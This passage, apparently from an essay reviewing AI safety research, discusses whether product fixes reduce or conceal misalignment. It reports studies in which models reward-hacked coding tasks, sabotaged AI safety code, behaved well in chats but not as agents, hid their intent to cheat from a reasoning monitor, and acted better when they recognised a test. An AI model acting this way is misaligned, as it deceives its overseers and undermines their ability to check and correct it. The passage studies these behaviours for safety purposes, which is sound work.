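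The evidence for reward hacking is stronger. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train real models. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Preventing the cheating prevented the wider misbehaviour. A company that stops reward hacking because its customers want working code may therefore also prevent misbehaviour that those customers would never have seen.

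The same study also supports the opposite worry, that an ordinary product fix may hide a problem. After standard safety training with chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved as an agent, so a developer that tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), from OpenAI, describes another form of hiding. A model penalised for writing down its intention to cheat learned to leave the intention out and often went on cheating. The anti-scheming experiment has a related weakness. The trained models more often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may not carry over to situations that do not look like tests.

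Researchers have not shown the same kind of hiding for commercial sycophancy fixes, though it is plausible. The direct evidence concerns reward hacking and covert actions. The evidence for transfer also comes mostly from reward hacking, and Denison and colleagues' result for sycophancy is much weaker.

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), Critch argues that nobody can adequately check whether a technical area will help or hinder human flourishing without a model of how people will use the results. For example, the same training to reduce sycophancy could help a company release a more honest adviser or make a persuasive sales assistant seem trustworthy enough to deploy, with identical capability scores in both cases.
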